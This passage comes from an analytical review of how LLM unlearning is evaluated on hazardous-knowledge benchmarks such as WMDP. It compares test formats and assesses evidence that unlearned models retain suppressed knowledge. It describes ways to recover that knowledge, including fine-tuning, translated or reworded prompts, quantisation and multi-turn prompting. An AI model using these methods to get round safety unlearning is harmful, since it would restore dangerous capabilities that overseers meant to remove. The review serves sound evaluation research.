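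The open questions about the targets are more informative, because DF-MCQ never trains on free text. The model refused 92.7% of them, and a version based on Qwen2.5-7B refused 88.2%, so training on lettered questions had changed how the models responded in a different format. But Sun and colleagues had partly selected for this outcome by adjusting the learning rate until the model declined to write a passage about the target. A model can also refuse a question while retaining the knowledge needed to answer it, as the previous experiments show.

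The yes/no questions are the closest thing to an independent test, since the researchers neither trained on them nor used them to choose settings. Because the model tended to refuse, they added an instruction to answer yes or no. The model then said "yes" to 78% of the true answers and to 58% or 66% of the false ones. With a different set of false answers, which included wrong options from the DF-MCQ training questions, it said "yes" to 75% or 69% of them.

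The gap between true and false answers was thus 3 to 20 points, compared with 52 to 70 points in the original model. With 23 questions about true answers, the 78% has a standard error of about nine points, so the remaining gap could be mostly noise. The drop is fairly good evidence that the model had lost much of its ability to tell true answers from false ones. Answer-text scoring would be a useful further check because it requires neither a letter nor a "yes".

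### Which formats resist unlearning most?

All these experiments used one format for unlearning and others for testing. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) mixed formats during unlearning. Its benchmark, SciUnlearn, contains claims from scientific papers in a public training corpus. For each claim, a language model wrote two questions in each of four formats: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason. An assertion–reason item asks whether each of two statements is true and whether the second explains the first.

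Paul and colleagues kept questions that the original model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, could answer. They split the questions about each claim into two forget sets, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. The table gives error rates on the set used for unlearning, for 170 computer science claims. All three methods train on a retain set. Gradient difference combines ordinary training on that set with gradient ascent on the forget set.

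| Method and forget set | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in-the-blank | Assertion–reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, set 1 | 15.2% | 67.3% | 38.6% | 50.6% |
| Gradient difference, set 2 | 2.9% | 49.5% | 11.8% | 20.6% |
| NPO, set 1 | 5.1% | 34.7% | 19.7% | 18.8% |
| NPO, set 2 | 1.4% | 46.5% | 19.7% | 12.4% |
| SimNPO, set 1 | 9.4% | 37.6% | 26.0% | 45.3% |
| SimNPO, set 2 | 2.2% | 11.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |

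Multiple choice had the fewest errors in all six runs, even though a model that guesses gets 75% of four-option questions wrong, compared with 50% of true/false questions. Ye and colleagues' two causes don't explain this result. The models had trained on multiple-choice questions with the correct letters as answers, so both the form and the labels were familiar. Clues in the options might have helped the models keep answering correctly.

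Paul and colleagues give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. They say that multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank both resist unlearning on the forget sets because these formats demand deeper understanding. On the retain sets, they say that multiple choice is the best preserved format and fill-in-the-blank the worst, because recognition survives better than generation. The order could differ between forget and retain sets, but multiple choice can hardly be both more demanding and easier than other formats.

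The error counts support only the finding about multiple choice. On retained claims from other papers, multiple choice again had the fewest errors in all six runs, but fill-in-the-blank had the most in only three. On retained information from the same papers as the forgotten claims, at least nine of the 11 fill-in-the-blank answers were wrong in every run. Such extreme results on so few questions may come from a fault in the questions or their scoring.

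Fill-in-the-blank is not a generation test here either, because the printed examples put two candidate answers beside the gap, such as "BERT-based/LSTM-based". The model has to write the chosen words instead of a letter, so the task is close to the copying test suggested for Ye and colleagues' token explanation. The higher error rates fit that explanation, but exact-match scoring could also have raised them by rejecting correct choices that were worded slightly differently.

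The true/false results may not reflect forgetting. After gradient difference on the first set, the model got 68 of 101 statements wrong, significantly more than it would by guessing. On the second set, which covers the same claims, it made no true/false errors. In both pairs of statements that Paul and colleagues print, the first is true and the second false. If they put the true statements in the first set and the false ones in the second, a model that had learned to answer "False" about these claims would do badly on the first set and perfectly on the second. Balancing true and false statements within each set would rule this out.

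Across all formats, applying gradient difference to the first set of questions lowered exact-match accuracy on that set from 94.2% to 58.2%, but lowered accuracy on the second set only from 89.2% to 88.2%. The unlearning mostly affected the particular questions it was applied to, and the model still produced the claims when given new questions in the same formats.

In a separate check, multiple-choice accuracy fell much further than in the table. Paul and colleagues took ten questions and put the four options in every possible order, giving 240 versions. Accuracy fell from 94.6% before unlearning to 47.5% afterwards. Ten questions may not be representative, but the result raises the possibility that testing the options in a single order overstates what the model can still recognise.

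They also tested 50 open questions after gradient difference. They calculated the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer, which rises as the model assigns that wording a lower probability, but did not look at what the model wrote. The mean rose from 1.39 to 2.59 and the median from 1.37 to 2.19. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of each token in the answer fell from about 25% to between 7% and 11%.

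The result shows that the reference wording became less likely, which Paul and colleagues call preliminary evidence that the unlearning extends to free-form generation. But the model might have expressed the same claim in other words, and the experiment included no open questions about retained claims, so it doesn't show whether those became less likely too. It therefore can't establish that the model stopped stating claims it could still pick from a list.

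### When "I don't know" is one of the options

An ordinary multiple-choice question has no "I don't know" option. *Unlearners Can Lie* added one to WMDP biology questions as a fifth option, always in position E. The original Zephyr-7B chose it 3.3% of the time. After RMU, the model chose it only 8.8% of the time and usually picked one of the other answers, even though its accuracy was close to chance.

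Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods, including NPO, chose E far more often. To test whether the meaning of E mattered, the researchers replaced its wording with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. The models chose E about as often as before. When the researchers randomised the option's position among the five, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The models had been choosing a position, so an evaluator who relied on the original layout would have mistaken a damaged model for one that could identify questions it couldn't answer.

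Refusals learned on open questions also carried over poorly to the "I don't know" option. The model trained with RMU and then trained to refuse declined to answer 63% of open questions but chose "I don't know" on only 19% of multiple-choice questions. The second figure varied widely with small changes to the prompt's layout, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points.

The researchers' own method, ReVa, trains an RMU model so that its activations on the topic resemble those of a model that is refusing. After this training, the model refused to answer 61% of open questions but chose "I don't know" on only 7% of multiple-choice questions. Hidden knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy was already near chance after RMU. The instruction to respond with a letter may have discouraged refusals, as it did in Epifantsev and colleagues' experiments on ordinary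 models. A model may therefore rarely choose "I don't know" even when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

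## Can a model that fails multiple choice still write the answer?

A model that scores near chance on multiple-choice questions might still explain the material when asked directly. For hazardous knowledge this would be the more serious error, because someone who wants help with a weapon won't provide answer choices.

A model that fails multiple choice might still be able to write the answer. RMU disrupts a model's processing of text that resembles the forget set. A WMDP question with its four technical options contains more such text than the question alone, so a short question in everyday words might disrupt the model less. Unlearning could also damage the model's handling of answer letters, which it doesn't need for a written answer. Fan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two formats on WMDP. The details of their test suggest that the model couldn't write answers it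 failed to choose, although the results seem at first to show that it could.

### Two models with the same multiple-choice score

Fan and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A typical run took 125 training steps on biosecurity text, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then tested the models on WMDP, measuring both multiple-choice accuracy and an entailment score, which is the share of written replies that a judge model classifies as implying the right answer.

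The RMU and NPO models scored almost the same in multiple choice, at 27% and 28%. But 16% of the RMU model's written replies implied the right answer, compared with only 2% of the NPO model's and 70% of the original model's. ELM scored 38% and DPO 24%.

Fan and colleagues plot the multiple-choice results for the other ten methods but don't give the numbers. They describe the refusal-based methods, among which they count ELM and DPO, as significantly less effective than the rest on multiple choice, meaning that models trained with those methods still picked the right letter more often.

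RMU and NPO changed the model in different ways, but the multiple-choice scores didn't show the difference. Fan and colleagues looked for it in the models' logits.

### What happens to the four letters

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns its scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

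where $V$ is the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, while a token that is 5 below another is about 150 times less probable.

For each model, Fan and colleagues compared the logits of A, B, C and D with those of the model's four highest-scoring tokens. NPO pushed the logits of all four letters close to zero and made them nearly equal. The NPO model's top tokens were meaningless, although their logits were much higher than those of the other models' top tokens. After RMU, the letters' logits stayed in roughly the same range as in the original model, but their order changed.

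The invented numbers below show how both patterns can lead to the same wrong letter. The correct answer is B.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Highest other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 22 | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| After NPO | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 35 |
| After RMU | 19 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 16 |

Letter scoring uses only the first four columns, so it gives D for both unlearned models. The RMU model would write D with a probability of about 0.8. But in the NPO model, D is less than a quadrillionth as probable as the top token, so the model would write something else.

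Fan and colleagues conclude that NPO lowers accuracy by suppressing all four letters evenly, while RMU does it by reordering them. But letter scoring compares the letters with one another, so lowering them all by the same amount would leave B ranked first and accuracy unchanged. NPO must have changed their order as well to bring accuracy down to 28%.

If the plotted logits are averages over many questions, they also can't show how well a model separates right letters from wrong ones. The correct letter varies from question to question, so the four averages could be nearly equal even for a model that picked the correct letter every time. Comparing the correct letter's logit with the other three on each question would show how well the model separates them. The overall level of the four letters' logits is more informative, and it differs clearly between the two methods.

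It is less clear that a model can still write usable text after RMU. Fan and colleagues print each model's reply to a question about the risks of obtaining virions (complete virus particles) when synthesising RNA virus genomes. The NPO model repeated "@nate". The RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone", which uses English words but does not answer the question. Fan and colleagues describe both replies as incoherent or nonsensical.

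### The written answers came from a list

Fan and colleagues deliberately included the options seen in their printed example. Before each question, they placed two solved examples in the form "C. tiger" to limit replies to the four given options and so make the entailment judgement more reliable. The models only had to copy out the right answer, so this was a recognition test with a written reply.

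The original model's score of 70% fits this. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, measured almost the same score, 71%, for that model on ordinary multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio. Removing the options should lower the score, since many of the questions are unclear without them.

A model that copied an option at random would be right about 25% of the time, so RMU's 16% is below chance and is no evidence of retained knowledge. The score depends on two things that Fan and colleagues do not report separately:

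$$\text{entailment score} \approx \text{share of replies naming an option} \times \text{share of those that are right}$$

If the RMU model guessed whenever it named an option, it would have scored 16% by naming one in 64% of its replies. The NPO model would have scored 2% by naming one in 8% of its replies. The gap between the two scores could therefore come entirely from how often each model named an option. Other combinations also fit the scores. For example, the RMU model could have named an option in 40% of its replies and been right in 40% of those.

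Even 25% is probably too low a baseline. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data picked the right option for about 40% of the biology questions, having seen very little of the target material. If such a model copied out its choices in the required form, its entailment score should also be about 40%, above DPO's 24% and slightly above ELM's 38%. The filtered models were also weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin with, so a version of Llama that had never seen the material might score even higher.

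Fan and colleagues' study lacks a comparison with that version of Llama, which would have to be given the same two solved examples and the same visible options as the unlearned models. Producing it would mean repeating Llama's training without the biosecurity text, which most researchers can't do. A more practical substitute would be to train the existing filtered models to reply in the "C. tiger" form, using questions on unrelated subjects.

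Fan and colleagues write that multiple-choice tests often overstate the success of unlearning. Their results support this only in the sense that the written test exposed damage in a model that seemed to have lost just one subject but could no longer write a sensible reply. The RMU and NPO models both scored lower in writing than in multiple choice, so the written test did not show either model revealing answers that the multiple-choice test had missed.

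The gap between RMU and NPO also depends on the model. It was 14 points on Llama but only six on Qwen2.5-14B, where the entailment scores were 34% for RMU and 28% for NPO. Guessing from the visible options could explain both Qwen scores.

### Broken text and forgotten facts

NPO also harms abilities unrelated to biology, so its low written score on Llama does not reflect clean forgetting. After NPO, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0% on GSM8K, which contains primary-school arithmetic problems, and 14% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple instructions. Fan and colleagues report that on Llama, too, NPO did much worse than RMU on these written tasks, and they warn that MMLU would miss this kind of damage. MMLU did show some of this damage, since the NPO model scored 46% and the RMU model 60%. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which an NPO-type model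 is asked the best way to catch a butterfly, and its reply soon turns into a string of "1." and "P". A model in that state would fail to write the answer to a biology question whether or not it still had the knowledge.

RMU does not avoid this entirely. In the same collection, an RMU model's reply to a harmless question about how virology relates to other sciences scored 1, while the original model's replies all scored at least 7. The researchers chose these examples because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures occur.

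Fan and colleagues also tested an NPO model on MUSE-Books, where the questions ask for short answers. The model scored only 2.1 on questions about the books it was meant to forget. When they reduced the precision of its weights to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantisation, its score rose to 30.3. Compression can't teach a model the contents of a book, so the low score must have understated what the model could do.

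It is unclear how much of that was knowledge of the books. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a model never trained on the books scored 0.289 on MUSE-Books questions, which would be 28.9 on this scale if they calculated their score in the same way. In that case, the compressed model did only about as well as the untrained one, and compression might have restored its ability to answer questions without bringing back the forgotten text. For RMU, the score on the same questions fell instead, from 24.4 to 8.2, and the score on material it was meant to keep fell from 59.6 to 25.8.

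On WMDP, by contrast, compression left the NPO model's multiple-choice accuracy at 28%. The two benchmarks differ in content and format, so we can't tell which explains the different outcome.

### Rephrased questions and solved examples

Doshi and Stickland had already asked in 2024 whether models that fail the standard questions would do better with other prompts. They tested Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct after unlearning with two methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text.

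In different versions of the prompt, they put five solved questions from an unrelated school or university subject before the real one, replaced technical terms with common words, turned the question into a poem, added filler text or translated it. Every version included the answer options.

Doshi and Stickland report each model's accuracy on all the questions and its accuracy on those it answered. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of questions it answered. The table shows this calculation for WMDP-Bio, with the standard prompt and with whichever changed prompt gave the highest accuracy.

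| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | Standard | 18.5% | 27% | 68.9% |
| | Bengali | 25.4% | 76% | 33.3% |
| Zephyr, RMU | Standard | 14.6% | 37% | 39.1% |
| | Hindi | 29.3% | 91% | 32.1% |
| Llama, LLMU | Standard | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% |
| | Hindi | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% |
| Llama, RMU | Standard | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% |
| | Five solved maths questions | 21.3% | 70% | 30.4% |

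The unlearned models left most of the standard questions unanswered, which is why they scored below 25%. The Zephyr RMU model is the one Li and colleagues released with WMDP. Feng and colleagues report a letter-scoring accuracy of 29.9% for RMU on Zephyr, about twice the 14.6% here. The prompts may have differed slightly, but the treatment of missing answers probably explains most of the difference.

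The way Doshi and Stickland chose models made missing answers more likely. For the models they trained themselves, they kept trying settings until accuracy on the standard questions fell below 20%, while limiting the loss of general ability. A model that had lost the knowledge and was guessing would score 25% or more and not qualify, so they were selecting models that either avoided the right answer or gave no answer.

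This makes their largest percentage gains misleading. They report a 1,750% gain in accuracy for Llama after LLMU when the cybersecurity questions were translated into Farsi, but accuracy rose only from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still well below chance.

On WMDP-Bio, accuracy rose mainly because the models answered more questions. Accuracy on the questions they answered fell for three of the four models. Some of that fall could be due to the languages themselves, since Doshi and Stickland give no scores for the original models on the translated questions. They also report only the best-scoring of many prompts for each model, which favours lucky results.

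The difference between LLMU and RMU resembles what Fan and colleagues found in their logit analysis. With the standard prompt, Zephyr answered only about a quarter of the questions after LLMU, but it got 69% of those right, slightly more than the original model's 66.5% across nearly all questions. LLMU seems to have blocked most answers without affecting the rest. However, the questions Zephyr still answered may have looked less like the forget set, so we can't infer from them how it would have answered the others. RMU left both models answering more often but much less accurately.

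Doshi and Stickland ran a significance test to confirm that the models' answers were not random. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy on answered questions was between 30% and 39%. A model that was never taught the material could score that well by using clues in the options, so the test doesn't establish that knowledge survived RMU.

Their other experiment gives better evidence. They used Wikipedia articles to try to make the models forget biology as a whole, then tested them on the biology subjects in MMLU. After LLMU, Llama's accuracy was 11.7%. Five solved chemistry questions raised it to 39.6%. The share of questions the model answered rose from about a fifth to about three fifths, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 57% to 64%, not far from the original model's 70%. Much of the knowledge must have still been there, because five chemistry questions can't teach much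 biology and 64% is well above the 39% or so that a model can get from the wording of MMLU options alone.

Fine-tuning gave an even larger recovery. Doshi and Stickland trained the unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. Afterwards the two Zephyr models scored 66.2% and 65.7% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 66.3% originally, and the two Llama models scored slightly more than their original 71.0%. Before fine-tuning, neither RMU model had scored above 30% with any prompt. So a model can fail multiple-choice questions under many rewordings even when most of its knowledge is still recoverable.

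These results don't show whether the models could have written the answers. Doshi and Stickland used free writing only to check general abilities. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama's score fell from 8.07 to 5.17 after LLMU on WMDP. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For Zephyr it rose from 7.9 to about 30,000 after LLMU, but only to 8.5 after RMU. Open questions would have been a poor test of the LLMU model's knowledge, since that model could barely predict normal prose. The RMU model would have been a much better candidate, but Doshi and Stickland didn't ask it any open questions.

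### Tests that leave the options out

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 fill this gap. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* comes close. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn the WMDP documents into questions with free-text answers, but used these for unlearning and measured progress by multiple choice.

They also estimated how low a score on the cybersecurity questions should go. In a sample of 128 questions, they judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. Gemma 2 9B, the original model, scored 58% overall. If unlearning brought it to chance on the other 108 questions and left the 20 harmless ones alone, its accuracy would be

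$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

Accuracy would be about 37% if the model got all 20 right. A drop to 25% would mean the method had also removed harmless knowledge or interfered with the model's ability to answer.

*Unlearners Can Lie* asks unlearned models open questions, but it does so to count refusals. It measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy and treats a lower score as a stronger effect. Epifantsev and colleagues reworded the WMDP biology questions so that they could be asked without options. This is the right kind of test, but they gave it to models that had not undergone unlearning.

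Reisizadeh and colleagues print two replies that an NPO model wrote to WMDP questions. One replaces the sensitive information with a row of asterisks and slashes, and the other is gibberish. They conclude that NPO effectively removes the target knowledge. Gibberish can't establish that, for the reasons already given, and the reply with placeholders may even be evidence against it. If the symbols appear only where the sensitive words would have been, the model still distinguishes those words from others, which looks more like suppression than removal.

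The same researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to WMDP-Bio as a fifth option and compared the probabilities the models gave to each option's wording. The NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time and the original model 12.4%. The NPO model may have chosen it for its meaning, because it no longer had the answers. But a model that had learned to avoid biological terms would also prefer this option, because it is the only one made up of everyday words. Replacing it with an irrelevant everyday sentence, like the one about Californian weather in *Unlearners Can Lie*, would show whether the meaning mattered.

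Feng and colleagues' open-generation test is closer to what is needed, but there too the options were probably visible.

The best evidence of hidden knowledge from a test without options is still O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-breaking result. In it, a model that did worse than the filtered models in multiple choice did slightly better than them in answer-text scoring. But answer-text scoring only required the model to rate wording it was given, not to write anything.

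None of these experiments shows an unlearned model that fails WMDP's multiple-choice questions but writes correct answers without seeing the options. The possibility remains open mainly because few researchers have tested it. The models and reworded questions needed for such a test already exist. Evaluators would have to sample several replies to each question and report how many are readable, since a model that writes gibberish would otherwise get the same score as one that lacks the knowledge.

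They would also need a never-taught model, because leaving out the options doesn't prevent all guessing. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 cybersecurity questions to find out why an attack on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on some and not others. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, and in 14% of the other seven. With so few questions, that difference could be chance. One of the two questions where accuracy recovered most asks what the "-max_len" flag does in LibFuzzer, a tool that looks for software faults by feeding programs unusual inputs. The answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input, which someone who had never heard of LibFuzzer could guess from the flag's name without seeing any options.

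## What does each result show about removal?

Suppose an evaluator tests an unlearned model on one fact with a multiple-choice question and then a short-answer question. The model can pass or fail each test, which gives four combinations.

| Multiple choice | Short answer | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model still has the fact; or the question gives the answer away, and the model guessed it both times |
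| Right | Wrong | Refusal of direct questions; token-level suppression, where the answer's words have become improbable but its letter hasn't; broken text; or removal, with a lucky guess or an item shortcut such as a longer correct option |
| Wrong | Right | Reordered options, where unlearning changed which letter ranks first but left the fact; or removal, with a lucky guess in the written answer |
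| Wrong | Wrong | Removal; refusal in both formats; or reordered options together with suppressed words or broken text |

The written reply can rule out some explanations for a wrong answer. If the model fluently answers that Mara Ellison's father was a baker, it isn't refusing or producing broken text, but the unlearning may have either removed the fact or suppressed the words "lighthouse keeper". The model may also never have known the fact, so the evaluator has to check first whether the original model knew it.

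Ye and colleagues found that models often pass multiple-choice tests but fail short-answer ones, especially after refusal training. Models that fail multiple choice but pass the short answer are much harder to find in published work. Fan and colleagues' results resemble this pattern, but their written test showed the model the answer options.

### Why a right answer counts for more than a wrong one

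Suppose that a model from which the fact about Ellison's father has gone would still write "lighthouse keeper" 2% of the time by guessing, and that a model in which the fact is only suppressed would write it 20% of the time. The evaluator asks once. The two possible results carry very different weight:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{suppressed})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{removed})}=\frac{0.20}{0.02}=10 \qquad\qquad \frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{suppressed})}=\frac{0.98}{0.80}\approx 1.2$$

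An evaluator who initially thought suppression and removal equally likely should be 91% confident of suppression after a right answer, but only 55% confident of removal after a wrong one. A wrong answer is weak evidence of removal because the model would usually answer wrongly whether the knowledge was suppressed or removed.

Repeating the question can give stronger evidence of removal. Ten wrong answers in a row favour removal over suppression by about 7.6 to 1, and twelve favour it by more than 10 to 1. These ratios depend on a guess that a model suppressing a fact still gives the right answer 20% of the time. If it does so only 3% of the time, it takes about 225 wrong answers in a row to reach 10 to 1. If the model never writes the right answer because training taught it to avoid those words, wrong answers slightly favour suppression, since a model that had lost the fact would occasionally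 guess right.

Wrong answers to questions about different facts can share a cause, so they don't accumulate as evidence the way right answers do. A model that has learned to refuse every question about Ellison will fail 200 of them, but the evaluator learns about only one habit. Right answers can share a cause too, such as a pattern in the questions, but a model needs specific information to write 200 different correct answers that are hard to guess.

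In multiple choice, right and wrong answers are closer in how much evidence they provide. Suppose a model without the fact picks the right option 40% of the time and a model that still has it does so 70% of the time. The 40% is about what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored on the WMDP biology questions. At these rates, a right choice favours retained knowledge by 1.75 to 1, and a wrong choice favours removal by 2 to 1. Either result on a single question is weak evidence, so a multiple-choice test needs many questions to be informative.

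Feng and colleagues describe the same imbalance in memorisation tests, which look for a short prompt that makes a model output an exact text. They treat a positive result as strong evidence that the information is present and a negative one as inconclusive. A positive result is strong evidence only if the prompt doesn't supply the answer, so they want researchers to disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add to the model or its prompt. By that standard, a right answer to a plain question is the best evidence that the information is present, because the evaluator has added nothing.

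### Why failing both formats doesn't prove removal

The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored badly in both formats in Feng and colleagues' comparison, yet training it on five unrelated examples restored nearly all of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In other models, a follow-up prompt restored some of the accuracy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* describes experiments in which researchers asked a model a WMDP biology question, recorded its answer by letter scoring, and then asked it to answer again. In one version, they told the model that its answer was wrong and removed that option. In another, they only asked it to reconsider, without saying whether it had been right.

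The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The middle column covers only the questions the model first got wrong, where guessing among the three remaining options would score 33%.

| Model | First answer | Second answer, first one struck out | All questions, after "reconsider" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 48.9% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 67.5% | 41.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 60.3% | 47.8% |
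| RMU | 26.9% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

After gradient ascent and NPO, the first answers looked like guesses, but the second answers were mostly right. The unlearned models did better than the original on second answers because the original had already answered the easier questions correctly the first time.

One likely reason is that the unlearned models kept choosing the same letter. On the cybersecurity questions, five versions of Zephyr with different unlearning settings all scored 26.57%, as they would if each always chose the same letter and it was correct for 26.57% of the questions. If so, ruling out that letter would let the model use its knowledge to choose among the others.

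The researchers compare the second answers with a baseline of 33%, which is too low. If a never-taught model picks the right option 40% of the time, removing one wrong option at random should raise its score to about 47%. The same calculation gives the original model about 71%. NPO's 60.3% and gradient ascent's 67.5% are still well above 47%, so most of the researchers' conclusion holds.

Asking the model to reconsider gives it no information about the answer, so the rise in accuracy from 24.9% to 47.8% after NPO is particularly good evidence that knowledge remained. However, the same request left the NPO version of Zephyr at 25%. When the researchers used higher learning rates to strengthen the unlearning, second answers became less accurate, but the models also stopped changing their answers. The researchers attribute this to rigid behaviour rather than deeper removal, which seems right,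 because the test can't detect remaining knowledge in a model that always repeats its first answer.

RMU's second answers were close to guessing, so the RMU model fails this test as well as the other two. But RMU disrupts how a model reads text on the topic, and all three tests contain such text, so the failures may share a cause. Doshi and Stickland restored RMU models almost completely by fine-tuning them on ordinary web pages, which is another reason not to count the three failures as separate pieces of evidence for removal.

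The researchers also varied the format of the conversation before the test question. The model first answered five other questions, and the researchers corrected its mistakes. For one NPO version of Zephyr, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 35.0% when the five were multiple-choice questions from the WMDP biology set, but was 24.8% when the same questions came without options. If the biology content had restored the unlearned knowledge, both formats should have raised accuracy, so part of the damage was probably to the model's ability to use answer letters. On Llama after NPO, both formats raised accuracy by about six points, as did multiple-choice questions about sociology.

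Failed tests, however many, cannot prove that a fact has been removed from a model, because an untried prompt or a little further training may still bring it back. An evaluator can report only that the unlearned model has done no better on any test so far than a model that was never taught the fact.

### Ordinary models have a format gap too

Models that have never been through unlearning can also recognise answers that they don't write. The clearest measurements come from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether models hold more factual knowledge than their answers show. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author, facts chosen because they are hard to guess and have one clear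 answer.

For each question they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and a larger model marked every answer right or wrong. If the samples didn't include the reference answer, the researchers added it. They then scored how well a model knew the answer as

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

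The ranking can come from any of four signals. Two measure how likely the model is to write an answer, one with a correction for length and one without. The third is the probability that the model replies "True" when it is shown a candidate answer and asked whether it is correct. The fourth comes from a linear probe of the model's activations. The researchers trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions.

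One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma usually answered "BMW". The question had two right candidate answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer to rank.

| Signal | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, corrected for length | 2 of 8 |
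| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

Gemma didn't write "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 samples, although the probe ranked it first.

The probe also scored highest on average for every model and every type of question. Its score was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best of the other three signals, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. Luck can't explain many of these cases. On the questions about spouses, each model gave an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

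The 40% figure compares a probe with a model's outputs, so it doesn't measure the gap between multiple choice and free text. The closest comparison is between the "True" signal, a kind of recognition test, and the probability that the model writes the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that the "True" signal did better for all three models and all four types of question.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared the two formats directly. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the answer and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They also asked short-answer and multiple-choice questions without the passage, in both directions (for example, where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played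 its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

When they had to answer immediately, the strongest models failed to reliably state a quarter to a third of the facts, even though they had stored at least 95% of them. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5, for example, could state 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But the models could recognise connections they struggled to state, since in multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

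Some of that recognition could come from clues in the questions. In one example from Calderon and colleagues, the question is which band a bassist formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is "Friends Again". A model can rule that out without knowing anything about the bands. The paper doesn't test a model that was never taught the facts, so it can't show how much such clues contribute, but they would have to be more common in reverse questions to explain the whole pattern.

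Letting models think before answering also helped those trained to do so recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't reliably state, compared with no more than 20% of the facts they didn't appear to have stored. An unlearned model might pass a test when it has to answer immediately but reveal the same fact after reasoning, so evaluators should test it with and without reasoning.

Neither study involved unlearning. To attribute a gap between test formats to unlearning, an evaluator therefore has to show that the gap was smaller before unlearning, using the same facts and prompts both times.

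### What should a test have to show?

Feng and colleagues set the strictest standard for unlearning. They argue that a model hasn't truly unlearned the forget set if it can still generate any information from it in any format. This standard makes sense when an attacker can choose the format. A developer who releases a model's weights can't stop anyone from pasting in a list of options, sampling a thousand replies or training the model further.

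Even a never-taught model would fail this requirement if it were taken literally, though, because it sometimes guesses correctly. A model could meet a looser requirement, that no format should reveal more knowledge in it than in a never-taught model. This still covers every possible prompt, so a test can show that a model fails the requirement but not that it meets it.

A second view is that the only formats that matter are those users will encounter. The same paper partly supports this view. It recommends designing tests around how people will use the model, and accepts that sensitivity to format isn't always a problem where one format is the norm. If a company uses a model only to draft replies to customers, it has good reason to care whether a former customer's address appears in those replies, but little reason to care whether the model could pick the address from a list. The argument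 is weaker for a general chatbot, whose users can ask anything in any form, as often as they like.

Others accept multiple choice as a standard proxy that is easy to run, for the reasons Li and colleagues gave when they chose it for WMDP. But a proxy needs to rise and fall with what it stands for, and unlearning can break that link by changing how the model handles answer letters. Researchers would have to check the link again for each new unlearning method.

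Multiple choice is therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a model still scores 65% on questions where a model that was never taught the material scores 40%, a more elaborate test is unnecessary. If it scores 40% or less, the evaluator has a reason to keep testing. Cost is less of a reason to stop there than it used to be. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of testing a leading model at about $500, using all ten of their questions for every fact, with eight samples each.

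### Can recognition alone do harm?

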